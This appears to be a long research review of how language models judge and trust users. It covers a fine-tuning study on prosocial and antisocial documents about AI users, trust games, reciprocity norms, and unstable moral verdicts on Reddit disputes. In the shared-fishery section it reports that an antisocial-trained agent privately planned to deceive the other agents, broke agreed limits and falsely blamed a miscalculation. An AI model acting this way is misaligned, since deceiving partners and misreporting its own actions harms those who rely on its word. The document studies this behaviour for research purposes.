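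A low opinion of users in general could be an honest factual mistake, since thousands of the model's training documents supported it. A reasonable judge with that opinion would still change its mind about a particular user given good evidence. Suppose that nine in ten users are exploitative, and that a considerate request is three times as likely to come from a harmless user as from an exploitative one. The odds that a new user is exploitative start at 9 to 1. After five considerate requests, if each counts as separate evidence, the odds fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and the probability that the user is exploitative is about 4%.

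Kumar and colleagues ran a similar test. Before each request, they showed the models five earlier requests from the same fictional user, with either prosocial or exploitative purposes. In one prosocial history, a college instructor asks for a lesson outline that will help students with different levels of preparation. In the exploitative version, the instructor asks for an outline that highlights testable shortcuts and gives the class an edge over neighbouring classes.

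For dual-use requests, the antisocial model attributed negative intent equally often after an exploitative history and a prosocial one. The other three trained models did so 26 to 29 percentage points more often after the exploitative history, and the original model 9 points more often. The antisocial model's rate was already 99%, so a bad history could hardly have raised it, but a good history could have lowered it and evidently did not. In a related test, the antisocial model attributed negative intent 85% to 95% of the time whichever history it had read. It might have discounted kind wording because the documents described users who deceive people, but a model that discounts all favourable evidence cannot recognise an honest user.

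The suspicion did not make the antisocial model safer. The researchers scored its choice of response from 0 for refusal to 1 for direct help. It averaged 0.79 on benign requests, compared with 0.87 for the original model, and 0.27 on malicious requests, compared with 0.03. It also used the history in the wrong direction, scoring 0.24 higher on malicious requests after an exploitative history than after a prosocial one. In Arpaly's terms, this looks like noticing a moral consideration without being moved by it, since the antisocial model identified malicious requests about as well as the other models did.

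### The trust game

To see whether the models would act on their opinions of people, Kumar and colleagues used the same kind of trust game as Yan and colleagues, in a version adapted from *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024). The model has $10 and can send any whole number of dollars, which the experimenter triples as before. If the model sends x dollars and gets y back, the final balances are

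model: 10 − x + y

other player: 3x − y

Suppose the model sends $4. The other player receives $12 and returns $5, so both gain, with the model ending with $11 and the other player with $7. If the other player had returned nothing, the model would have had $6. A selfish player who will never meet the sender again returns nothing, and a sender who expects this should send nothing. But people typically send about half of their money, according to *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025).

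With no information about the other player's past, the antisocial model sent an unfamiliar person $3.47, which was less than the prosocial model sent but more than the $1.54 sent by the original model. A low score on the trust questionnaire therefore did not necessarily mean that a model would send less money.

In other rounds, the model first saw a record of ten exchanges between the other player and earlier participants. The record showed either generous returns (reciprocal) or very small ones (exploitative). The researchers also had a random device with the same record decide how much to return in the person's place, with the rest still going to the other participant. The table gives the average number of dollars sent.

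| Who decides, and the record | Original | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, reciprocal | 6.21 | 8.6 | 7.26 |
| Device, reciprocal | 5.13 | 8.9 | 8.98 |
| Person, exploitative | 3.93 | 4.3 | 0.08 |
| Device, exploitative | 3.64 | 5.4 | 7.19 |

After the exploitative record, the antisocial model sent a person $0.08 and a device $7.19. The prosocial model sent $4.3 and $5.4, and the original model treated the person and the device almost alike. General stinginess can't explain the antisocial model's behaviour, because it sent the device more than either of the other models did.

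### Aversion to betrayal

People also treat a risk differently when another person controls the outcome. *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2003) compared a simpler trust game with a gamble. In the trust game, a player could keep $10 or hand it to a partner, for whom it became $30. The partner then returned either $15 or $8 and kept the rest (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011, *How to explain risky choices in trust games*). In the gamble, chance determined which of the two amounts the player got. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked players how likely the $15 outcome would have to be before they gave up the sure $10.

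Someone who cared only about their own average winnings would take the risk if the probability p of the better outcome were at least 2/7, or about 29%, because 15p + 8(1 − p) is then at least 10. According to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, people generally wanted at least a 30% to 40% chance of the better outcome when chance decided. In the United States, Switzerland and Brazil, they wanted 10 to 20 percentage points more when a person decided. *Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, reports the same general tendency across six countries and attributes it to an added aversion to being betrayed.

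The antisocial model's caution towards the person could be a strong version of this aversion, but it can also be defended morally. A person who keeps nearly everything ten times has chosen to exploit ten people, while the participant paired with a device is not responsible for what the device returns. Sending money only to the second respects that difference. Ten poor returns are also better evidence of what a person will do next than of what a random device will do, since the device's returns might be bad luck. The $0.08 is hard to criticise in any case, because a sender who expects almost nothing back loses money on every dollar sent. The prosocial model's $4.3 looks more like a mistake, especially since it sent nothing after seeing only three exploitative exchanges. Kumar and colleagues leave open the possibility that it was being generous, not trusting.

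The defence explains less convincingly why the antisocial model treated the person and the device so differently. The original model had the same information about both but sent them similar amounts. Training on documents about AI users then created a gap of about $7, although it gave the model no new facts about either. The documents might have strengthened a reasonable concern about betrayal, but whether they did depended on the motive Gemma had written into them.

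The antisocial model's treatment of AI users is harder to defend. When the other player had a record of reciprocating, the model sent $7.26 to someone described as a person but only $3.66 to someone described as a regular user of AI assistants. The original model sent $6.21 and $5.99, respectively. Both players were people who could betray the sender, and their records were equally good, so neither betrayal aversion nor responsibility explains the difference.

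The antisocial model did not seem to predict a loss from the AI user. Both it and the prosocial model forecast a return of about $15 if they sent the full $10, yet the prosocial model sent about $8.60. The comparison is imperfect because the models made their forecasts and decisions in separate conversations, but the label "AI user" appears to have acted as an irrelevant cue that outweighed a good record.

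### Sharing a lake

Kumar and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and each tries to earn as much as possible from fishing over the long run. Every month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught and discuss what to do next. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, so the group can continue indefinitely.

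| Group | Runs reaching month 12 | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

A single antisocial agent caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while each of its companions caught 10. In all 15 runs, it planned in its private reasoning that month to mislead the others. In 32 of the 39 cases where it had promised a limit, its next request was for a catch above that limit.

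In one run, the antisocial agent caught 25 tons in the first month, and the 35 tons left in the lake grew to 70. It then proposed a limit of 15 tons each, and the others agreed. The next month it asked for 25 tons again and took the last 24 in the lake. It told the group that it had miscalculated, though it had planned the catch in advance. The other agents were also partly responsible. A stock of 70 tons can sustain a catch of only 7 tons each, so the limit they accepted was too high. They caught 46 tons between them, so only 9 tons would have remained even if the antisocial agent had kept its promise.

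An agent that distrusted its companions might overfish to get its share before they emptied the lake, but it would not need to deceive them about its own catch. The model had been trained on documents describing exploitative users, and it became more exploitative itself, both in this test and in others. On a personality test, it chose answers typical of psychopathy 96% of the time, compared with 2% for the original model. GPT-4o rated its replies to eight open-ended questions at 23 out of 100 for alignment with human values, down from 84. Some of its behaviour in the trust game may therefore reflect a change in its own character as well as a low opinion of others.

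The training may also have made some models worse at the task. Five prosocial agents managed the lake less well than five original ones, although their training documents described only helpful people. In one conversation among five antisocial agents, two turns had nothing to do with fishing and instead described a user whose request for a summary concealed a plan to discredit a colleague, much as a training document would. The researchers had tried to reduce such failures by giving every model extra training in using tools, but some remained.

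### Other explanations for the effect

The documents sometimes described how AI assistants behave, so the antisocial model might have learned bad behaviour from those descriptions instead of learning distrust from the descriptions of users. Kumar and colleagues generated new antisocial documents meant to leave out assistants' conduct, though a few descriptions of it remained. A model trained on these endorsed the antisocial description every time, and none of the 15 groups with one such agent sustained the lake for a year. After seeing an exploitative record, it sent $2.09 to a person and $9.35 to a device. Its other choices were often more generous than the first antisocial model's.

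Another model, trained on texts about misbehaving AI systems, rarely endorsed the antisocial description of users and did not plan to deceive the other fishers. But its alignment score was 85, about the same as the original model's, so it is a poor test of whether misalignment in general causes distrust. A better test would use a model that behaved as badly as the antisocial one but had not been trained on texts about users.

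Another possible cause was the gloomy tone of the antisocial documents. To test this, the researchers trained a model on sad stories in which nobody was to blame, such as one about a late frost that ruined an orchard. This model sent less money than the original model, but it attributed bad intentions to users far less often than the antisocial model did. Tone may therefore explain part of the drop in money sent, but not the antisocial model's suspicion of users. Most differences between the prosocial and antisocial models also remained when the researchers adjusted activations linked to personas and emotions, unless the adjustments were very large.

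### Results that did not carry over to OLMo

OLMo's beliefs changed in much the same way as Qwen's. Without a record, the prosocial version of OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $3.4 and the antisocial version sent $1.1. However, the antisocial version expected slightly more money back ($13.2 compared with $12.6), so a lower forecast does not explain why it sent less.

After an exploitative record, the antisocial version of OLMo sent $1.5 to a person and $3.5 to a device. This gap is in the same direction as Qwen's but much smaller. Qwen's antisocial version also sent more to a device than its prosocial version did, whereas OLMo's sent less than its prosocial version, which sent $6.5. A general reluctance to send money could therefore explain part of the behaviour of OLMo's antisocial version.

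The fishery results were weaker too. No group with one antisocial agent reached the twelfth month, but only 7 of 15 groups with one prosocial agent did, and every group of five prosocial agents failed. Groups of five original OLMo agents succeeded in only 3 of 5 runs. Because the original agents often exhaust the lake by themselves, it is harder to tell how much damage an antisocial agent adds.

### Synthetic documents and simulated partners

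The other players in these experiments were all descriptions or language models, and no person gained or lost money. The antisocial model's suspicion might show up differently in a long conversation with a real user, who could object to an accusation or explain a request. The two models tested are also much smaller than the largest commercial systems, and they were trained on the documents after their developers had turned them into assistants. A company would more likely include such text in pretraining and then train the model further with feedback, which might weaken or hide the effect.

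The documents were also more one-sided than real writing about AI users, which mixes accounts of homework, office work, kindness and fraud. Kumar and colleagues chose this contrast to test whether descriptions of users can change a model's behaviour at all, and did not try to estimate how much existing reports have done so. In an exploratory survey, they asked five leading models why people use AI. All five put legitimate self-advancement first, though the same models made very different decisions in the games.

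## Judging others by their past conduct

In the trust game, Kumar and colleagues' models sent more money to people whose records showed that they had treated earlier participants well. This could reflect moral judgement or pure self-interest, because such people are more likely to send money back. Research on cooperation explains when selfish agents will reward good conduct, and provides a test of whether a judge responds to the reasons behind a person's record or only to the record itself.

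### Direct and indirect reciprocity

*Direct reciprocity* means helping people who have helped you, while *indirect reciprocity* means helping people who have helped others, which requires some way of finding out how they behaved. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies indirect reciprocity with the donation game, a standard model. Two strangers meet once, and the donor can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. In the next round they switch roles and meet new partners, so nobody can repay or punish a previous partner.

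Suppose that helping costs a donor called Anna $1 and gives the recipient $5. Everyone can see everyone else's history, and donors help anyone who has not cheated. If Anna helps now, she loses $1 but will receive $5 in the next round. Let γ be the value to her now of a dollar in the next round. If she goes on helping whenever she is the donor, her costs and benefits alternate and add up to

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

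If she refuses, nobody will help her again, so she gets nothing from then on. She therefore does better by helping whenever γ is greater than c/b, which is 0.2 here. This holds only if the players don't know which round is last. If they knew, the last donor would gain nothing by helping, so the donor before would gain nothing either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so nobody would help.

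Anna may help honest strangers and shun cheats out of the same self-interest as Kant's shopkeeper. An AI agent that treats people the same way has not necessarily made a moral judgement.

### When Anna refuses to help a cheat

The simplest rule for assigning reputation is *image scoring*, in which helping makes a donor's reputation good and refusing makes it bad. This is a first-order norm because it depends only on the donor's action. A second-order norm also depends on the recipient's reputation, so unlike image scoring, it can excuse a donor who refuses to help a cheat.

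In the first round of this example, Ben refuses to help Cara, who has always helped others. In the second, Anna refuses to help Ben because of what he did to Cara. In the third, Dev decides whether to help Anna based on her reputation.

| Round | Image scoring | Second-order norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ben refuses Cara | Ben becomes bad | Ben becomes bad |
| 2. Anna refuses Ben | Anna becomes bad | Anna stays good |
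| 3. Dev meets Anna | Dev refuses her and becomes bad | Dev helps her and stays good |

Under image scoring, three people end up with bad reputations although only Ben cheated. Anna could have kept her good reputation by paying $1 to help Ben, so the rule gives people a reason to reward cheats. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) notes that image scoring cannot distinguish punishing a bad recipient from exploiting a good one. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes image scoring as evolutionarily unstable, meaning other strategies can displace it.

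Likelihood ratios show why it matters whom Anna refused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selfish people refuse 95% of all recipients, while fair people refuse 95% of cheats but only 5% of honest people. A selfish person is then 19 times as likely as a fair one to refuse an honest person like Cara, so Ben's refusal is strong evidence against him. Selfish and fair people are equally likely to refuse a cheat like Ben, so Anna's refusal is no evidence about her. A score that deducts one point for each refusal treats the two acts as equally bad.

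Even a second-order norm doesn't account for Anna's motive. If she had never heard about Cara and refused Ben out of stinginess, she would keep her good reputation by luck. Third-order norms also account for the donor's own earlier reputation, so a refusal can be excusable from someone with a good record but not from a known cheat. Eight of these norms, known as the "leading eight", are particularly good at sustaining cooperation, but they don't account for motives either.

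### How language models judge the refusal

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 21 language models on cases like Anna's. They wrote 43,200 prompts in which a donor helps a recipient or refuses to, with varied names and settings. Each prompt also told the model its earlier opinion of the recipient, and the model had to call the donor good or bad. This design tests whether a model judges the same refusal differently when the recipient's reputation changes.

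Nearly all the models agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing one is bad. They disagreed about bad recipients, for whom there are four common norms. The table shows how the donor is judged under each norm and the level of cooperation the norm produced in a simulated population of 100 people, where help gave the recipient five times what the donor gave up.

| Norm | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient | Cooperation |
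|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Most models approved of helping a bad recipient, and their verdicts on refusals fell between image scoring and simple standing. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing, so they took more account of whom the donor had refused. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, was close to image scoring, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning, and would usually condemn Anna because her conduct is bad under both norms.

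The cooperation figures assume that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. When people in the simulation formed their own opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced almost no cooperation. If Dev has not heard that Ben cheated, he will think that Anna refused an honest man. Under stern judging, he will then also think badly of anyone who helps Anna, so one gap in his knowledge leads to several wrong judgements. Image scoring is cruder and unfair to Anna, but it avoids this problem because it ignores Ben's reputation, so it can work better when information about other people is unreliable.

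Pires and colleagues also gave four of the models the goal of maximising cooperation. The judgments of all four moved towards image scoring, which supports less cooperation than simple standing when reputations are shared. The models may have treated condemning every refusal as the way to encourage helping.

Nearly all the models also gave verdicts that varied with the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names, much as refusals varied with a user's declared identity. The setting had a larger effect, some of which may be reasonable, since refusing someone food can be worse than refusing them money. But a donor's name doesn't affect whether a refusal was justified.

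These results are good evidence that many recent models respond to a fact that can justify a refusal, but weaker evidence that they understand why it can. The models were told that the recipient was bad, and may treat unkindness to anyone with that label as acceptable. A harder test would describe what Ben did to Cara without calling him bad, and vary whether Anna knew about it. A judge who cared about reasons would excuse Anna's refusal more readily if she knew.

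### Groups with one bad member

Judging a refusal is harder when it affects several people. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied a game in which three players can each pay into a common pool. The game multiplies the total and divides it equally among all three, including any who paid nothing. The norms that kept cooperation most stable shared the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player in good standing should pay if both partners are good, but hold back if exactly one is bad.

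The researchers then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each possible action 50 times. They called the actions X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the answers. Both models tended to approve of paying and disapprove of holding back regardless of the partners' reputations, which is close to image scoring. In further tests, the prompt either summarised the leading eight norms or stated the aim of sustaining cooperation and resisting free riders. Both additions made the models more likely to approve of holding back, especially when both partners had bad reputations. When only one did, the models approved of it in a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving to prevent exploitation reliably.

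This conclusion uses stable cooperation as the standard, and a moral judge might use another. If the game doubles the pool, each dollar paid in gives every player about 67 cents. A player who withholds a dollar to punish one cheat also deprives the innocent partner of 67 cents, which is a good reason to hesitate. Forgiveness can also help a group recover. In 12 of the 128 most stable combinations of norm and strategy, a population with too few good reputations can get stuck with almost everyone counted as bad. Occasional undeserved good marks help it escape.

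Concern for the innocent does not explain all of the models' leniency. Without the additional guidance, they also tended to disapprove of holding back when both partners were bad, where no innocent partner loses anything.

### Acting on a partner's score

A model that judges a story sensibly may still behave differently when it plays a game. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does. Before choosing, the model saw a short history of its partner and a public score between −5 and 5, which rose by one for each past cooperation and fell by one for each defection.

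The three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones. For the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, the gap was 37 points. Cooperation rose less when the researchers said the choice would be public instead of anonymous, by about 12 points for the reasoning models and about 4 points for the others.

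Cooperation also generally rose with the partner's score in anonymous single rounds, where self-interest can't explain the pattern because a selfish player would defect against everyone. The models may have thought that good partners deserved better treatment, or they may have associated a high number with cooperation. *SODE* can't show which, because it uses image scoring, which lowers a player's score for defecting regardless of whom they defected against. A partner with −5 could have exploited five honest people or refused five cheats.

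When nobody was watching, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a score of 5 than against those with a score of 4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models were exploiting highly trustworthy partners because they could do so without damaging their own reputation. But the difference was small and at one end of the scale, so it is weak evidence of that motive.

The researchers also had the models play 30 rounds against programs that were either generous or exploitative. On average, the reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more often with the generous programs, while the instruction-tuned models cooperated about equally with both. One instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B, became more cooperative after a betrayal. Reminding Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score widened its gap from 53 to 80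 percentage points. Since the reminder mentioned the score but not fairness, Qwen3-8B's different treatment of the two kinds of program must have depended at least partly on calculation.

### When a good record earns less trust than none

Larger models don't necessarily make better use of a record. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, play four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. They rescaled the average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

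| Conditions | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round, no record | 0.072 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.587 |
| New partners, with their recent actions | 0.321 |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' actions as well | 0.227 |

Direct reciprocity worked much better than indirect reciprocity. The fullest record shows whom a partner refused and how that person had behaved, which is enough to tell Anna from Ben, but the models did no better with it. The reported margins of error for the two kinds of record, ±0.138 and ±0.097, overlap, so the extra information may not have made things worse. The models may have difficulty using long histories, since showing fewer past rounds tended to improve cooperation in a separate test with the prisoner's dilemma.

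The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, which suggests that they trusted the cooperative partners less. They did respond to bad conduct, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

That comparison is confounded by timing. All the players started together, so partners lacked a history only in the first round, and partners who had just cooperated appeared only in later rounds. By then, other players might have exploited the model and made it less likely to cooperate with anyone. Introducing newcomers halfway through would separate the effect of having no history from the effect of playing early.

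Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points, so the games are weak evidence of how the models would treat people without that instruction. In the games with new partners, the models' explanations often mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions (58%) but did not mention reciprocity.

### Gossip in place of scores

Gossip can include reasons that a score leaves out. Zhu and colleagues tested gossip in several games, including a donation game in which only the donor and recipient saw what the donor did. The recipient then posted a message about it to the whole group, in one of five tones of varying severity. Across eight models, groups that gossiped cooperated more than groups that did not, and players who kept cheating gradually lost others' help. Messages that only marked a player as good or bad could not fully replace the written ones.

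In a version of the donation game with no fixed end, most models rarely cooperated without gossip. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time, and GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time. Zhu and colleagues consider helping under these conditions a strategic mistake, because a selfish donor gains nothing from it. It could also be ordinary generosity, which their standard does not count in a model's favour.

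A written message could explain that Anna refused Ben because he had cheated Cara. But in this game Ben writes the message about Anna, and he has a strong reason to leave Cara out. Zhu and colleagues report that the system still worked despite untruthful gossip because agents could compare the gossip with their own experience. Dev cannot make that comparison if he has never dealt with Anna or Ben.

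### Deeds and questions earlier in a conversation

Past conduct can also influence a model when it is irrelevant to the decision. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked eight open models to act as a named person facing a moral choice. In one case, the model plays Alex, who has accidentally received a credit of €30 and can return all of it, half or none. The prompt first describes something good, neutral or bad that Alex did earlier, while the decision and the options stay the same.

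Gemma 2 9B was 15.4 percentage points more likely to choose the morally best option after a good history than after a bad one, while the difference for OLMo 2 1B was only 0.1 points. Good histories usually had a larger effect than bad ones, and adding good deeds generally strengthened that effect. The overall pattern was statistically significant in five of the eight models.

Alex's past is reasonable evidence of what Alex will do, but it is not a reason for Alex to keep or return the money, which belongs to someone else either way. A model acting as Alex might be predicting what Alex would do or deciding what Alex should do. La Cava and Tagarelli therefore also attributed the same history to another person. The history's effect on the choice shrank in four models, so those models were responding at least partly to whose deed it was. But in three models, the other person's history still changed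 the choice. Another person's good deed is no evidence about Alex, so it probably acted as a cue in those models.

A harmless question can change how a model treats the next request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with 60 requests for an opinion on which institution of a certain type deserved a particular criticism. In one condition, the user first asked a neutral factual question about the same type of institution. This lowered compliance with the later request in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. Claude Opus 5's compliance rate fell from 29.3% to 10.8%, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 46.0% to 11.5%.

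A neutral question gives no reason to think worse of the user, so the drop is unlikely to be a sound judgement of character. The models may have become less willing to offer an opinion right after giving a factual answer. Jordan used only one family of requests, and the effect may differ for other kinds. Persuasion studies have also found that appeals to authority and earlier commitments can affect whether models comply.

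These results matter for any experiment on whether AI systems trust users more when they have a good record. If one user has made five considerate requests and another has made none, the AI might treat them differently because of the first user's record or just because that user has had an earlier conversation. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem because their considerate and exploitative users had made the same number of earlier requests.

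## Moral verdicts when the same dispute is retold

People who ask an AI assistant about a quarrel usually give only their own side, so the assistant must judge both people from one person's account. If it judges by the morally relevant facts, its verdict should stay the same when someone retells the story without changing those facts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this on 2,939 real disputes.

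### Eleven ways to retell a dispute

The disputes came from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The posts all dated from the first three months of 2025, so they were less likely to be in the models' training data. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each dispute. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

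Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the judges, rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three made a trivial edit, such as changing the weather or removing a background sentence. Two changed the point of view, and six added a persuasive remark for or against the narrator.

In one post, the narrator writes in casual, unpunctuated prose that an ex they had dated for seven months gave them his old gaming chair and told them to keep it. The third-person version describes the same events but calls the two people "the main person" and "their partner", losing both the casual style and the ex's sex. Style can affect a model's judgement, as the dialect experiments showed, and sex apparently can too. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison that changes only the gendered words in posts from the same forum.

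Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that every one kept the central conflict. However, one noticed unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in 8.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

Verdicts, like refusals, can vary by chance even when the text stays the same, so the rate of flips after rewriting has to be compared with how often verdicts change without it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original post three times, used the most common verdict as the baseline, and counted a flip when the verdict on a rewritten post differed from that baseline. The table gives the percentage of disputes on which the three original runs disagreed, then the percentage of verdicts that flipped after each kind of rewrite.

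| Model | Disagreed with itself | Trivial edit | Point of view | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 |
| All | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 |

Trivial edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. The researchers treat these flips as noise because models disagreed with themselves 4% to 13% of the time across repeated runs. This explanation is less convincing for GPT-4.1, which flipped almost twice as often after trivial edits as it disagreed with itself. The comparison also makes it easier to dismiss flips as noise, because one odd verdict in three runs counts as self-disagreement, while a flip depends on a single new verdict. Trivial edits may therefore have had a small real effect. Changes in point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, well above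 the noise for every model. Verdicts on 37.9% of the disputes were stable under trivial edits but not under a change in point of view.

For a finer measure of noise, the researchers took 200 disputes and collected 15 verdicts on each from every model. They then calculated the normalized entropy,

NE = −(1 / log 5) Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of the 15 verdicts in category k. NE is 0 if all the verdicts agree and 1 if they spread evenly over the five categories. Suppose a model blames the other party 12 times and no one 3 times. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or about 0.50. Dividing by log 5, which is 1.609, gives an NE of 0.31. A split of 14 to 1 gives 0.15, close to DeepSeek's average of 0.157. GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.043.

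A model's entropy on the original post helped to predict whether rewriting would flip its verdict. To stop one odd verdict from affecting both numbers, the researchers measured flips against the first verdict and calculated entropy from the other 14. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. (The abstract gives a higher range.)

Verdicts flipped most often in morally ambiguous disputes. Those that blamed the other party flipped 8.9% of the time and those that blamed the narrator 29.8%, compared with 50.6% for verdicts that blamed everyone and 54.0% for those that blamed no one. The ranking is more reliable than the exact rates, which seem too high to fit the overall flip rate of 12.4%. The paper also gives a different rate for no-fault verdicts elsewhere, 30.2%. A small influence could change any judge's verdict in an evenly balanced case, but people are especially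 likely to want advice about such cases. The flips were often important, since 58% of them changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

### The wording of the question

One of the two point-of-view rewrites told the story in the third person and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person, removed references to Reddit and ended with "Am I at fault?" instead of "Am I the asshole?" It still flipped 21.3%.

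The models also appear to have received different instructions with these rewrites, and verdict labels that said "at fault" instead of "asshole". Someone can be at fault for forgetting a birthday without being an asshole, so some flips may be reasonable answers to a different question. If the new wording caused all the flips in the first-person version, changing the narrator added only about 6 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the two rewrites also changed the style of the posts in different ways.

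Other tests confirmed that the form of the question affects the verdict. On 100 unedited disputes, asking for an explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions for a model, flipped 22.5%. When the models received only the post, with no instructions or list of verdicts, 55.0% of verdicts changed. In that condition, the share of replies blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many replies gave practical advice without blaming anyone. Ordinary users who type in a story without asking for a formal verdict give the model much the same input.

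Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the form of the question affects verdicts more than any change they made to the story. But the comparison is uneven, because they chose the disputes for these tests so that four of GPT-4.1's verdicts were equally common. In the main experiment, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, which was the most stable verdict. The new sample therefore contained more disputes whose verdicts were likely to change anyway.

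The 55.0% figure also depends on another model, which sorted the free-form replies into the five categories and matched each of two human raters only about half the time. That model agreed with them much better on whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the fall in blame is more reliable than the exact number of flips.

### When self-defence backfires

One narrator had often seen his girlfriend become very anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, he asked if she was sure and tried to change her mind, and she felt judged. He ended his post by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models blamed no one. After Gemini replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models blamed him.

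Across all the disputes, this kind of edit raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. A remark that friends disapproved of what the narrator had done caused the largest shift, raising the share by 4.3 points. Of the edits meant to help the narrator, the most effective was a claim that the other party had behaved this way before.

The models seem to have treated confessions as honest and self-defence as suspicious, as people often do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call these rules of thumb "credibility heuristics". A simple preference for people who present themselves well would not easily explain these results, because confident claims of innocence did not help the narrator. Nor would a preference for modest people, because edits in which narrators criticised themselves or reported criticism increased blame overall.

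Some of these reactions may be sound. A narrator who admits that "this isn't the first time" is reporting more bad conduct, which is morally relevant. Saying only "I feel like I messed up" adds nothing about what happened, although it might suggest that the narrator has left something out.

The self-justifying edits also removed material from the posts. The researchers had told Gemini to cut any remarks that contradicted the claim of innocence, and in one post it cut the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up". A narrator who shows no remorse may deserve more blame than one who does. Adding the claim only to posts that never expressed remorse would show whether self-defence itself increases blame.

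Other kinds of self-presentation may still affect models' verdicts. *SyPS* (2026) reports that models' moral approval can depend on whether users express confidence, uncertainty or distress, and that testing with a single neutral prompt may therefore understate sycophancy.

### Explanations and reasoning traces

After the tea post changed, Claude called the narrator "paternalistic" and DeepSeek wrote that he had overstepped by trying to influence his girlfriend's decision. Both criticisms apply equally to the original post, in which he did the same thing. The explanations seem to have followed from the verdicts, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue that such explanations are rationalizations rather than a record of how the model reached its verdict.

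They also counted words that express confidence, such as "clearly", and words that express doubt, such as "perhaps". Explanations of the third-person versions were more confident than those of the originals by 0.082 words per 100, or about one word in 1,200. A user reading a single paragraph would rarely notice the difference.

Letting a model reason at length before answering made its verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict across three forms of the question in 69.2% of cases with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so in 61.3% of cases, compared with 58.6% for the ordinary version.

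The researchers had Gemini examine 9,819 written traces of such reasoning. In 58.3% of them, the model leaned towards a verdict in the first third of its analysis. Only 28.4% contained a serious attempt to check the conclusion, for example by making the best case for the other party. When a dispute's traces contained some checking under all three forms of the question, agreement between the verdicts was 37.9%, compared with 76.2% when they contained none. The checking probably didn't cause the inconsistency, because models are likely to both reconsider more and give more varied verdicts when a dispute is hard.

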